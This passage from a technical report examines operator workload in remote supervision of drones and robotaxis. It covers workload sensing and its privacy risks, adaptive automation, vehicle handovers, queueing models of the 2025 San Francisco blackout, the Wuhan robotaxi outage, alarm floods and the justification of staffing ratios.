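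Kenan and colleagues avoided chest straps by using a webcam to count blinks and a thermal camera to measure facial temperature. They still attached skin sensors to two fingers of each operator's dominant hand, which would be awkward for anyone who types all day. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) investigates whether the pattern of a person's movements, recorded on video, reflects workload. A standard webcam can capture these movements, so the method would suit a desk job if it works there.

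When a sensor slips or its battery runs out, the display should show the operator's state as unknown. If it shows "normal" by default, a colleague may send more work to an operator whose chest strap has come loose and who may already be overloaded.

According to Abioye and colleagues, individual calibration requires extensive data from each user, which is often impractical outside the laboratory. A company would have to repeat the calibration at least whenever the signals drift or the job changes. It would also need examples of real overload, and since it should not create these with live vehicles, a simulator is the obvious place to collect them.

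### Privacy and the use of data against staff

Heart and brain recordings reveal more about the operator personally than logs of requests and clicks do. A heart recording made to detect overload could also reveal an irregular heartbeat. A microphone picks up private conversations, and a webcam films whoever walks past. Abioye and colleagues tested only one person, a member of their own team, partly because ethics approval for collecting other people's brain signals is complicated. An employer who wants to collect such data every day from people who depend on their jobs should face stricter conditions than a researcher working with volunteers.

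The most serious risk is that the employer uses the data against staff. A manager could rank operators by their workload estimates, refuse a promotion to someone who "overloads easily" or give more vehicles to anyone who looks calm. After an accident, the company could cite an overload alarm and blame the operator for not asking for help, even though the company had decided how many vehicles the operator supervised. If most of the detector's alarms are false, many of these judgments would also be wrong.

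Such uses would also make the detector less reliable. Operators who expect punishment have good reason to loosen a sensor, postpone difficult work or avoid speaking near the microphone, which would leave the company with worse data about the people it most needs to protect.

A reasonable arrangement is to process the signals at the operator's desk, delete the raw recordings immediately, and keep only the overload estimate for a short, fixed period. The operator should see her own estimate and be able to correct it, for example by marking an alarm as false. The shift leader needs to know when someone needs help, but doesn't need a history of each person's heart rate. Staffing reviews can use team totals if the team is large enough that individuals can't be identified.

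Deleting data quickly can hinder an accident investigator who wants to know whether the operator was overloaded. The investigator can judge much of this without body data, from logs of the queue, the time of each request and the operator's responses, so the company can keep those logs for longer. If it also wants to keep overload estimates after an accident, it should agree with staff beforehand on who may see them, and exclude them from discipline and performance reviews. Operators should be able to refuse body sensors without losing shifts or pay. The control room has to be safe without the sensors anyway, since some of them will not be working on any given day.

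## Relieving an overloaded operator

The table lists five ways the control room can reduce an operator's load when a long queue or a detector shows that she has too much to do, starting with the one that disturbs her least. The times are rough estimates for a drone fleet.

| Measure | Time to take effect | New work it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back low-priority messages | A few seconds | A backlog to read later |
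| Reorder the queue | A few seconds | Getting used to the new order, and answering people who have waited longer |
| Let automation take a task | Seconds, once the software has detected the overload | Checking the automation, then taking the task back |
| Pass vehicles to a colleague | Half a minute to several minutes | Briefing the colleague, who has to learn each vehicle's situation |
| Slow or stop part of the fleet | Seconds for a drone that can hover, longer for a car that has to find a safe place | Watching the stopped vehicles, calling passengers, restarting |

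An urgent problem may justify going straight to the last row. If the power-line drone is 40 seconds from closed airspace, halving its speed gives the pilot another 40 seconds, which is more than a colleague could provide so quickly. Stopping has limits, though, because a hovering drone uses up its battery and a stopped car may block the road. The operator should restart vehicles one at a time. If three drones set off together and each flies for about three minutes before it needs her attention, all three will need it at about the same time.

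### Messages and the queue

In a 2005 interview with Avionics, Dylan Schmorrow described a system for soldiers that delayed low- and medium-priority messages during tasks that required their full attention, but still delivered urgent ones. A drone company could do the same with routine messages. If two arrive every minute and the software holds them for ten minutes, the operator will then have 20 to read, which takes 100 seconds at five seconds each. The software should therefore delete any that no longer matter and release the rest gradually.

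Fewer interruptions may not reduce overload much on their own. In *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation*, Juárez, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues (2026) tested 25 pairs, each with a pilot in a simulator and an engineer advising by radio. A traffic light, controlled partly by the pilot's brain signals, showed the engineer when to speak. The light alone reduced the time pilots were overloaded from 14.2% of the session to 13.8% and hardly changed their reaction times. Vibrating cues for the pilot reduced overload to 10.5%, and adding the light to the cues reduced it to 7.6%, so the light may be more useful combined with other help.

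The paper's main result is a 31% drop in communication errors with both kinds of help, but it defines an error as an attempt to speak while the light is red. The drop therefore shows that engineers followed the light, which is weaker evidence than a drop in pilots' mistakes would be.

Reordering the queue can help when some requests are more urgent than others. Suppose three requests are waiting, each takes 20 seconds, and the last one to arrive has a 30-second deadline. An operator who handles them in order of arrival finishes the urgent one after 60 seconds. If the software moves it to the front, she finishes it after 20 seconds, and the other two wait 20 seconds longer. The software should never move the request she is reading, and it should set a maximum wait so that she eventually gets to minor requests. If all three requests have a 40-second deadline, one will be late in any order,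 so she needs help other than reordering.

### Letting automation take a task

Adaptive automation takes on or hands back work according to the operator's current state or load. For example, software that normally waits for the pilot to approve each detour could, during overload, fly simple detours unless she vetoes them within ten seconds. But she has the least time to check the software when it has the most freedom to act. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a paper on simulated air traffic control, distinguishes stepping in late from not stepping in at all when automation misses a conflict between aircraft. Automation should therefore first take tasks in which a mistake does little harm. At a robotaxi desk, it could start with reminding passengers about seat belts rather than deciding whether a school bus is loading children.

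Automated help can also create more work than it removes. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment by Mary Cummings and colleagues in which people supervised a network of unmanned vehicles while software proposed new plans at three rates. Rapid replanning could cause high workload and worse overall performance. When workload peaks, the software should probably propose fewer changes, even if each one would slightly improve the mission.

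Either the operator or the software can trigger the change. An operator knows things that no sensor records, such as an awkward phone call she expects in a minute. But Afergan, Peck and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Difficulty Using Brain Metrics of Workload*, point out that an overloaded operator may have no time to ask for help, and one who is losing interest may not notice it.

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes three kinds of signal that software can use to decide when to relieve an operator: critical events, the operator's performance and her body signals. An event such as an airspace closure gives an early warning, but the same event may overload a beginner and leave an expert with time to spare. Signs of poor performance, such as late answers, appear only after trouble has begun, and the cause of a body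 signal is often unclear.

A more sensitive trigger can add to the operator's workload, because unnecessary shifts of work between person and machine give her more to monitor. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, cites an experiment in which heart-rate triggers shifted work more often than performance triggers did. Vogl also argues that evidence of a risk does not show that intervening will reduce it, so the software must be allowed to do nothing. The software could sensibly start small, reversible measures by itself, such as holding messages, and offer larger ones for the operator to accept. She should be able to request or cancel either kind.

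### Preventing rapid switching

An operator can't rely on help that keeps switching on and off. Suppose the software estimates her workload on a scale from 0 to 100 every 30 seconds and gets 68, 72, 69, 71, 66, 73, 64, 58 and 49. If help starts at 70 and stops below 70, it will start and stop three times in four minutes. If it starts at 70 but stops only below 50, it will start and stop once.

The gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping help has to be larger than the effect of the help. If help lowers the workload estimate by 15 points, an operator at 70 drops to 55. With a lower threshold of 60, the help would stop, her workload would return to 70, and the help would start again. If the lower threshold is 50, the help stops only when her workload without it would be below 65, so it does not restart immediately.

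The software can also average its estimates and wait between changes. Afergan and colleagues' system added or removed a drone only when its average confidence over eight seconds exceeded 80%, then made no further change for 20 seconds. Aricò and colleagues averaged brain signals over 30 seconds, which is too slow for a 40-second deadline.

Keeping the help on for a minimum time, such as two minutes, gives the operator time to benefit from it. She should still be able to end it early, and a fault in the automation should override the minimum. Before returning a task, the software should warn her and wait until she has finished her current decision.

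### Does the timing of help matter?

In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested whether body signals could show when to help operators of simulated unmanned aircraft. A program learned to read workload from these signals and started the help when it detected high workload. Afergan and colleagues describe the help as slowing the aircraft or presenting an alert. Operators performed better with this help than without it, and they improved significantly more than when the help came at random times. The improvement was also greater when Wilson and Russell individually set the difficulty level that triggered the help, instead of using a group average.

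A slower aircraft is easier to supervise at any time, so showing that the body signals contributed anything required a comparison with random timing rather than with no help at all. In service, slower aircraft would also complete less work, and a company would have to weigh that loss against the better performance.

Afergan and colleagues made a similar comparison with 12 people who guided three to seven simulated drones around no-fly zones. In one ten-minute session, the software removed a drone when brain signals indicated high workload and added one when they indicated low workload. In the other, it made the changes at random, 20 to 40 seconds apart.

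| Average per session | Timed by brain signals | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Drones under control | 4.41 | 4.69 |
| Drones that entered a no-fly zone on the way to a target | 3.25 | 5.00 |
| No-fly zones entered | 4.75 | 7.42 |
| Drones waiting for attention at any moment | 1.14 | 1.37 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the number of drones under control. But the random version sometimes gave another drone to a person who was already busy, which may have made its results worse than those of a fleet of constant size. The experiment therefore shows that well-timed changes are better than badly timed ones, but not that they are better than no changes. The drones also appeared and disappeared without a handover. With a change about every 30 seconds, real colleagues would have to exchange around 20 drones in ten minutes, and the briefings alone could overload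 them.

Aricò and colleagues tested a display that adapted to workload with 12 air traffic control students near the end of their training. When brain signals indicated high workload, the display hid non-critical alarms and aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, and highlighted the aircraft that was calling. Students worked significantly faster with it than without it, but their workload ratings were not significantly lower. The experiment did not test keeping the simpler display on all the time, so the brain signals may have been unnecessary.

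Two other tests provide weaker evidence. In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) guided eight pilots through a preflight checklist in virtual reality, comparing guidance that adapted to brain signals with a baseline and with random guidance. They report that pilots using the adaptive version were more often at an optimal load for working memory and perception, and finished sooner, but eight pilots are too few for a firm conclusion. Heard and colleagues found that nearly all workload estimates in the overload condition were lower with their adaptive system. However, the algorithm that triggered the help also produced those estimates, so independent evidence is still needed that the operators were better off.

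There is reasonable evidence that the timing of help matters in short simulator sessions. There is much less evidence that timing it by the operator's body signals works better than timing it by the length of the queue, and none of these experiments compared the two.

### Workload after a peak

Removing vehicles may relieve an operator less than expected from the drop in their number. Hunt and colleagues showed seven-second clips of drones to two online groups, of 16 and 18 people, who rated the workload. Ratings tended to stay up after a small reduction in the number of drones. For instance, ten drones would typically feel at least as demanding after a clip with 12 as after another clip with ten. After a small increase, ratings were generally the same or lower, so ten drones would feel no harder after a clip with eight than after another clip with ten.

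Both effects on workload disappeared when the number of drones changed by eight or more. However, people identified the missing drone less accurately after an increase of eight and more accurately after a decrease of eight. Several participants described large increases as stressful.

Hunt and colleagues suggest easing operators in with small increases and using large changes to overcome the lingering workload. In a control room, this would mean taking several vehicles away at once and returning them one at a time. Returning them gradually is sensible in any case, but the evidence for a single large cut is weak. Participants watched only brief clips, the samples were small, and the paper reports averages with standard errors but no significance tests. Participants may also have tended to rate close to their previous rating, which could produce both small-change effects without any lingering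 workload.

Seven-second clips also can't show how long an operator needs to recover after ten difficult minutes. Until someone measures this, a shift leader could keep the help in place for a few minutes after the queue clears. The leader could then ask the operator whether she is ready before returning the first vehicle to her.

### Handing a vehicle to another operator

There is no settled procedure for passing vehicles between remote operators. In February 2026, a NASA-sponsored working group on multi-aircraft operations still had a subgroup developing best practices for handoffs, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026). A company could begin with the following steps and test them in a simulator:

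1. The shift leader chooses a colleague with spare capacity and a vehicle that is unlikely to need attention in the next few minutes.
2. The colleague accepts the offer and opens the vehicle's display. The first operator remains responsible for the vehicle.
3. The software fills in a short summary, and the first operator adds anything it can't know. The minimum is the vehicle's identity and position, its current task and next action, any unresolved problem with its deadline, limits such as battery or a weak connection, and anything the operator has already tried or promised.
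4. The colleague explains in their own words what the vehicle is doing, what will happen next and what might need action first. The first operator corrects any mistakes.
5. The colleague says "I have drone 4", the first operator confirms, and the software transfers control. Both screens show the new owner, and only that person can send commands.
6. If either person fails to confirm, the vehicle stays with the first operator.

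The summary can be short: "Drone 4, following the line east, turns at tower 12 in three minutes, battery 45%, gusts have pushed it off course twice." In step 4, a colleague who repeats these words shows only that they heard them. A better check is to ask what they would do if another gust pushed the drone toward the line.

A shared display makes the briefing easier. Kenan and colleagues explain that people sitting together can coordinate through gaze and gesture, while people working apart have to put more into words. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a short replay of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks, both of which help drone supervisors who return after an interruption. Either might also help a colleague who is new to the vehicle.

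Handing over at peak load can make matters worse, because the overloaded operator has to take time to brief a colleague. Suppose three requests arrive together, each with a 40-second deadline, and the operator needs 20 seconds for each. Alone, she answers two in time and the third 20 seconds late. If she first spends 30 seconds briefing a colleague about one of them, she finishes her own two after 50 and 70 seconds. The colleague then needs 20 seconds to understand the scene and 20 to decide, and also finishes after 70 seconds, so all three answers are late.

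If the colleague instead takes the third request from a shared queue, without a briefing, they can answer it after 40 seconds, and all three requests are answered on time. This works only if the display shows everything the colleague needs. If it doesn't, slowing or stopping the third drone is safer.

Handing over a quiet vehicle also takes time. In the fan-out example, each drone takes up 10% of the operator's time, so she needs five minutes to recover the time spent on a 30-second briefing. If a software summary reduces her part to ten seconds, she recovers the time in 100 seconds. Handovers are therefore most useful before a workload peak that the control room can foresee, such as one caused by an approaching storm. Afergan and colleagues removed only drones with a clear path, because participants in a pilot study found this less disruptive than losing a drone that needed a new route.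 An overloaded operator should likewise finish the problem she is working on and hand over a vehicle that does not need her yet.

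## How workload shifts when many autonomous systems depend on one another

Most of the capacity estimates so far assume that vehicles' problems are unrelated. They fail when many vehicles need help for the same reason, as when a blackout causes hundreds of cars to send the same question to the same operators. Demand can then grow further, because a car that stops to wait for an answer may block other cars, which then need help too. Besides judging one scene at a time, someone now also has to decide which cars to help first and deal with a fire department that wants one of them moved.

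### Why a shared pool works well on ordinary days

A company can give each operator her own vehicles or let a team answer requests from one shared queue. In the fan-out example, a drone flies for 180 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The table compares one operator with seven such drones to ten operators who share 70, under the same queueing assumptions as before.

| | One operator, 7 drones | Ten operators, 70 shared drones |
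|---|---|---|
| Operator busy | 64% | 70% |
| Average wait | 19 s | 1 s |
| Requests that wait over 20 s | 32% | Under 1% |

Each pooled operator does slightly more work, but drones hardly wait, because they wait only when all ten operators are busy. Random peaks in demand also matter less in a larger group. If requests are independent, a team that expects four in a given period will usually get two to six, while a team that expects 100 will usually get 90 to 110.

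A drawback of pooling is that the operator who takes a request may never have seen that drone before. If unfamiliarity adds ten seconds to every interaction, 70 drones would take up all of the ten operators' time. To keep utilization at its level without the added delay, the team could supervise only about 50 drones.

Suppose the authorities close the airspace over a whole city and all 70 drones request a detour at once. Even if every operator is free, each has seven requests to handle, so the last drones wait two minutes. Pooling the operators no longer helps, because the wait would be just as long if each operator had her own seven drones.

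The pool still helps if the closure affects only seven drones. A single operator handling all seven would reach the last one after two minutes, whereas a pool with three free operators would reach it in about ten seconds. Pooling protects against events that are small compared with the pool. A company that wants protection against a citywide event needs operators whose other vehicles are outside the city.

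### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. A car that has asked waits for an answer, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

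Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's Chinmay Jain later blamed the scale of the blackout combined with the software's caution at fully dark intersections. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun set just before 5 PM.

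The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines the two filings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 PM | The first fire crew reaches the substation, finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3 PM | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
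| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5:28 PM | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders about a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers call about a car blocking Grant Avenue, near a working fire |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Ten minutes after the call about Grant Avenue, a dispatcher was still on hold. Between about 3 and 8 PM, dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The 911 center received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average. Most of these had nothing to do with robotaxis, so time on the hotline took dispatchers away from other emergencies. Mayor Daniel Lurie began texting Waymo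 the locations of blocked streets and sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *CA*, an account of the mayor's handling of the crisis.

The hotline had failed six months earlier, so Waymo had notice that it was a weak point. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

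The harm done by the stopped cars is hard to measure. SFMTA found 42 incidents between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency expects that the true numbers are higher, because its staff put their main duties before record-keeping, but it concedes that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the outage. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, while city records show at least four such incidents.

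### Did 1,500 cars stop?

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) puts the number of confused robotaxis at more than 1,500, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) also gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled cars. Both mistook stops for cars. Waymo reported 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 PM, and only 829 of its cars drove there during those hours, an average of 1.9 stops per car. The number of different cars that stopped is not public, but it can't be higher than 829.

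The 1,593 stops were not all at dark signals either. The commission counts any stop of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. According to Waymo, the total may include stops caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behavior. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. But the count treats a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one, and stop lengths would be a much better measure of the obstruction. SFCTA notes that Waymo's representatives declined to give those lengths at a city hearing in March 2026.

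The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week. Most individual crossings therefore went well. A test of single cars at single intersections would probably have missed the problem, which was that the doubtful cases all went to the same people at the same time.

### How the delay can grow tenfold

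KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote assistants for its roughly 3,000 vehicles, but Waymo says 70 are on duty at any given time, so it must employ more than that. The number on duty during the blackout is not public.

A rough model can combine the figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars with invented values for the rest. Suppose 600 cars are in a dark area and each requests help after every five minutes of driving. The other 2,400 cars, some of them in other cities, each request help after every 50 minutes of driving. All requests go to the same 70 assistants, who spend S minutes on each. W is the total delay per request in minutes, including S and the time in the queue.

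A car in the dark area drives for five minutes and then waits for W minutes, so it makes one request every 5 + W minutes. Together, the 600 cars make 600/(5 + W) requests a minute. The assistants can answer 70/S a minute. If requests come in faster than that, the delay grows until the two rates are equal:

600/(5 + W) + 2400/(50 + W) = 70/S

The delay eventually stops growing because a waiting car can't make another request. The table gives the solutions for assistants who need half a minute or a minute per request.

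| | S = 0.5 minutes | S = 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants busy on a normal day | 42% | 84% |
| Total delay in the blackout | 1.4 min | 13.6 min |
| Cars standing still in the dark area | 130 of 600 | 440 of 600 |
| Cars standing still elsewhere | 70 of 2,400 | 510 of 2,400 |

On a normal day, when each of the 3,000 cars asks for help every 50 minutes, even assistants who need a full minute per request would keep the average time in the queue below one second, because they work as a pool. A manager who looked only at normal-day waiting times would see almost no difference between the two teams. In the blackout, however, doubling the time per request makes the delay nearly ten times as long. A blackout may well lengthen S too, because assistants need longer to judge a crowded intersection without signals than a misplaced cone.

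With the slower team, more cars are stopped outside the dark area than inside it. All the cars share one queue, so a simple request from a car in another city also waits 13.6 minutes. Waymo's account of December 20 covers only San Francisco, so it doesn't show whether delays spread to other cities. A company could prevent that by reserving some assistants for unaffected cities, but cars in the dark area would then wait even longer.

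The same equation can be used to compare remedies. These results are for one minute per request:

| Change | Total delay | Cars standing still in the dark area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 min | 440 of 600 |
| Cars in the dark area ask every 10 minutes | 10 min | 300 of 600 |
| Half the cars in the dark area leave the road | 6 min | 160 of 300 |
| Twice as many assistants | 1.4 min | 130 of 600 |
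| Cars in the dark area ask every 30 minutes | About 1 min | 20 of 600 |

Keeping up with all the requests would take about 147 assistants, more than twice the normal team. Few companies would pay 77 extra people to be on standby for a blackout, and calling them in takes time. In this example, more than 300 cars would be waiting after the first five minutes. Reducing the number of requests is faster, but halving it would achieve little because the assistants would still be overloaded.

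The rates are invented, so the model can't reconstruct what happened in San Francisco. It also leaves out cars blocking one another, which would make the real delay longer, and it describes the delay only after it has settled. The model is mainly useful for showing planners which numbers matter, including the time per request, which a company can measure before anything goes wrong.

### What Waymo changed

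Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. In a regional outage, cars that meet dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale, according to its blog post. The checks added little work for staff when the fleet was small, and became a heavy load only when hundreds of cars needed them at the same time.

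A second change is an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. On December 20, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the supervisors that the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That protocol makes sense for one stuck car, but in a surge each continuing trip may add another request to the queue.

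The confirmation checks guarded against a car misjudging an intersection. Under the new arrangement, if the software makes the same misjudgment throughout a marked region, there may be nobody checking. A badly drawn blackout region could affect hundreds of cars, whereas one assistant's wrong answer about a school bus in Austin affected only one. The person who marks a region should therefore have a colleague check it, and the company should watch the first crossings closely.

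Both changes also apply only to dark signals. On July 4, 2026, several robotaxis stalled in heavy traffic after a fireworks show, and some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks took hours to reach them because of the same congestion, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. On November 18, 2026, Waymo's cars blocked flooded intersections before the company paused service at around 11 AM, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). An alert that counts only questions about dark signals would miss both events, but one based on the total length of the queue might catch them.

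When more storms approached five days later, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at 4 AM, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Suspending service is the surest way to prevent a surge in requests, because parked cars send none. However, the company loses revenue and riders have no service while the cars are parked. The approach also works only for predictable events, which do not include substation fires.

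### Which car to help first

An overloaded team must decide which requests to handle first, and handling them in order of arrival can be a bad choice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the robotaxis in images from the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. Smith also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

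Suppose six robotaxis are stopped in one lane at a dark intersection and each has requested help. None of them can move until an assistant answers the front car, which can then leave and make room for the next. A single answer may be enough for all six if the software can apply it to the others.

Some of the information needed to set priorities isn't in any car's request. Only the fire department knows that the car on Grant Avenue is blocking an engine, and it must tell someone who can move the car to the top of the list. In San Francisco, it had to do so through the hotline, which had its own queue. According to SFCTA's summary of the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests for assistance was also a cause of the slow hotline answers, so both channels were overloaded at the same time. A company should staff the hotline with people who don't also answer the cars, because a dispatcher's call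 is most urgent when everyone else is busy.

Waymo has since created a system for ranking operational problems by priority, and Cooper said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that a line is now always open for large events. A California law also sets a 30-second limit for reaching a human operator. The city's fire and emergency departments asked for their "avoid the area" notices to be fed directly into the cars' software, but Cooper would not commit to this. A direct feed would remove the need for a phone call and would work even if nobody at Waymo were free to answer. From July 2028, another state law will require companies to notify local authorities of their cars' location and status in a system-wide failure, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

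Koopman, who criticized the companies' letters to Senator Markey, called the robotaxi stalls during the blackout an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The evidence largely supports this description, because nearly all the cars could drive on once they had an answer, and the company knew they would wait for one.

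### Wuhan, where more advisers might not have helped

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. In a preliminary statement, police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out without help.

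The police did not explain the malfunction. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published on a Chinese news site 100 days later, attributes it to a loss of communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy of stopping where they were. The column reports about 80 to 100 stopped cars and several rear-end collisions. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them.

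If the column is right, adding remote advisers could not have restarted the cars in Wuhan, because the cars could not receive their advice. Extra staff could still have calmed passengers by telephone, told the police where the cars were, or driven out to collect them. In San Francisco, the cars were waiting for staff, so more staff would have shortened the delay. A company planning for surges needs to know which kind of help each type of failure requires, since remote assistants and recovery crews have different skills and can't easily replace each other.

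The more useful remedy is a car that can handle problems without a connection. A draft national standard in China, completed in June 2026, would, according to the column, require a car with an unstable link or no remote assistance to carry out a reasonable strategy by itself. Stopping in a fast lane is a safe stop only if other drivers react in time. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for such stops, and has suggested that a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not should arguably have a lower automation rating. If the car can reach the curb, a slow response from remote assistance mainly inconveniences its passenger.

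### Alarm floods

The process industries faced common-cause demand decades before robotaxi companies did. On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, escaping hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, about one every two and a half seconds. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid was building up in the plant. The operators had little chance of working this out while acknowledging alarms, too many of which were high priority.

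In an alarm flood, one disturbance sets off alarms faster than anyone can deal with them. ISA-18.2, a US standard for alarm systems, now lists about one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about two as the most she can manage over long periods. A flood begins when more than ten reach her in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, the rate was about 125 per operator in ten minutes, even if the two operators divided the alarms evenly.

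These limits rest largely on industrial experience and don't transfer directly to a robotaxi desk. In the invented example, each assistant would receive more than eight requests every ten minutes on an ordinary day, four times the manageable rate for alarms. But a refinery alarm interrupts other work and may need a long diagnosis, while requests from cars are the assistant's main work and reach her one at a time.

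The limits are more relevant to the shift leader, who has to follow the whole operation. Six hundred separate alerts about dark signals would be useless to a leader, but a single message could replace them: "Dark signals, 600 cars, still spreading". Software can group alerts this way if they share a location and a type of problem. But grouping could hide the one car whose situation is different, such as a car at a dark signal with a fire hose across the road. An alert that mentions people on the road or an emergency vehicle should therefore stay outside the group.

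### What a team has to know

Situation awareness is harder to define for a team than for one operator. Endsley defines team awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. By this definition, 70 assistants don't all need to know everything. The assistant who answers a car's request needs to understand the intersection the car is at, the shift leader needs to see how quickly the queue is growing, and the person on the hotline needs a list of the cars blocking emergency vehicles.

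In San Francisco, the necessary knowledge was split among organizations. Waymo knew which cars had asked for help, and the fire department knew where its engines were stuck. PG&E could best estimate when the power would return, but its estimates proved too optimistic. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the error became clear at about the time Waymo decided to suspend service. Projection, the third level of situation awareness, therefore depended partly on another company's forecast. A shift leader who relies on such a forecast should decide in advance what to do if it is wrong, for example by setting a queue length at which the service stops regardless of when the power is due back.

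An assistant may notice a pattern before the software detects it. In the first minute of the hypothetical blackout, about seven requests in ten would concern dark signals, so she would probably suspect a large outage after a few answers. Her suspicion is useful only if she can quickly report it to someone with the authority to act. Waymo has incident managers on duty around the clock, and they can call on more than 100 specialists. During a surge, the person in charge should not answer requests from cars, however long the queue is. Doing so would add less than 2% to the capacity of a team of 70 and leave nobody watching the whole fleet.

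A company can test a team's awareness with a version of the freeze technique, pausing a simulated blackout to ask each member separately which districts are dark, whether the service is still running and who is talking to the fire department. It should score the answers for accuracy as well as agreement, because team members may all say that a colleague is talking to the fire department when nobody is. City agencies should take part in some of these exercises. SFMTA has asked California's regulators to require robotaxi companies to join such exercises when a city requests it.

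### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force plans to have at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that accompany crewed fighters, by 2032. In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey warned that connecting all the aircraft could "risk drowning people in the data." *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the number of drones per pilot is still unclear. Earlier proposals ranged from three to eight per fighter.

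Cropsey was giving a senior official's judgment and presented no workload measurements, but there are good reasons to take the warning seriously. A robotaxi assistant has no car of her own to drive, whereas the fighter pilot is flying an aircraft in the same danger as the drones. If an enemy radar threatens the whole formation and each of eight drones needs only five seconds of attention, the pilot spends 40 seconds on them when the fighter itself most needs attention, and the formation can't stop and wait. A ratio that works on a quiet patrol is therefore weak evidence about combat, and a trial has to include threats that affect the fighter and all its drones together.

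More data can also mislead the pilot about how much is known. Suppose three drones report the same enemy aircraft. The pilot could mistake it for three aircraft, or take the reports as independent confirmation although two of the drones are repeating what the third one's radar detected. The display should combine the reports and show how many separate sensors detected the aircraft. Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be simple even if the technology behind them is complex. That would help, provided the simplified display still shows when the evidence is weak.

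The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another during operations. This would create a pool of operators, so a busy pilot could hand a drone to one who is free. In a large attack, however, the pilots nearby would probably all be busy with the same threat. A drone that loses its pilot's attention at that moment needs a safe task it can continue alone, such as holding its position in the formation or flying home.

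## Justifying a staffing ratio and keeping it under review

A company that lets one pilot supervise four drones should be able to show why four is safe, under what conditions, and what would make it go back to three. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asks robotaxi companies for a similar argument about their driving software, called a safety case. *Express Terms*, the text of the DMV's rules, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the software does not pose an unreasonable risk. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, manufacturers must refine the safety case throughout the life of the system. The argument for a staffing ratio also needs updating, because its evidence goes out of date when the drones, the pilots or the work change.

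### The evidence file

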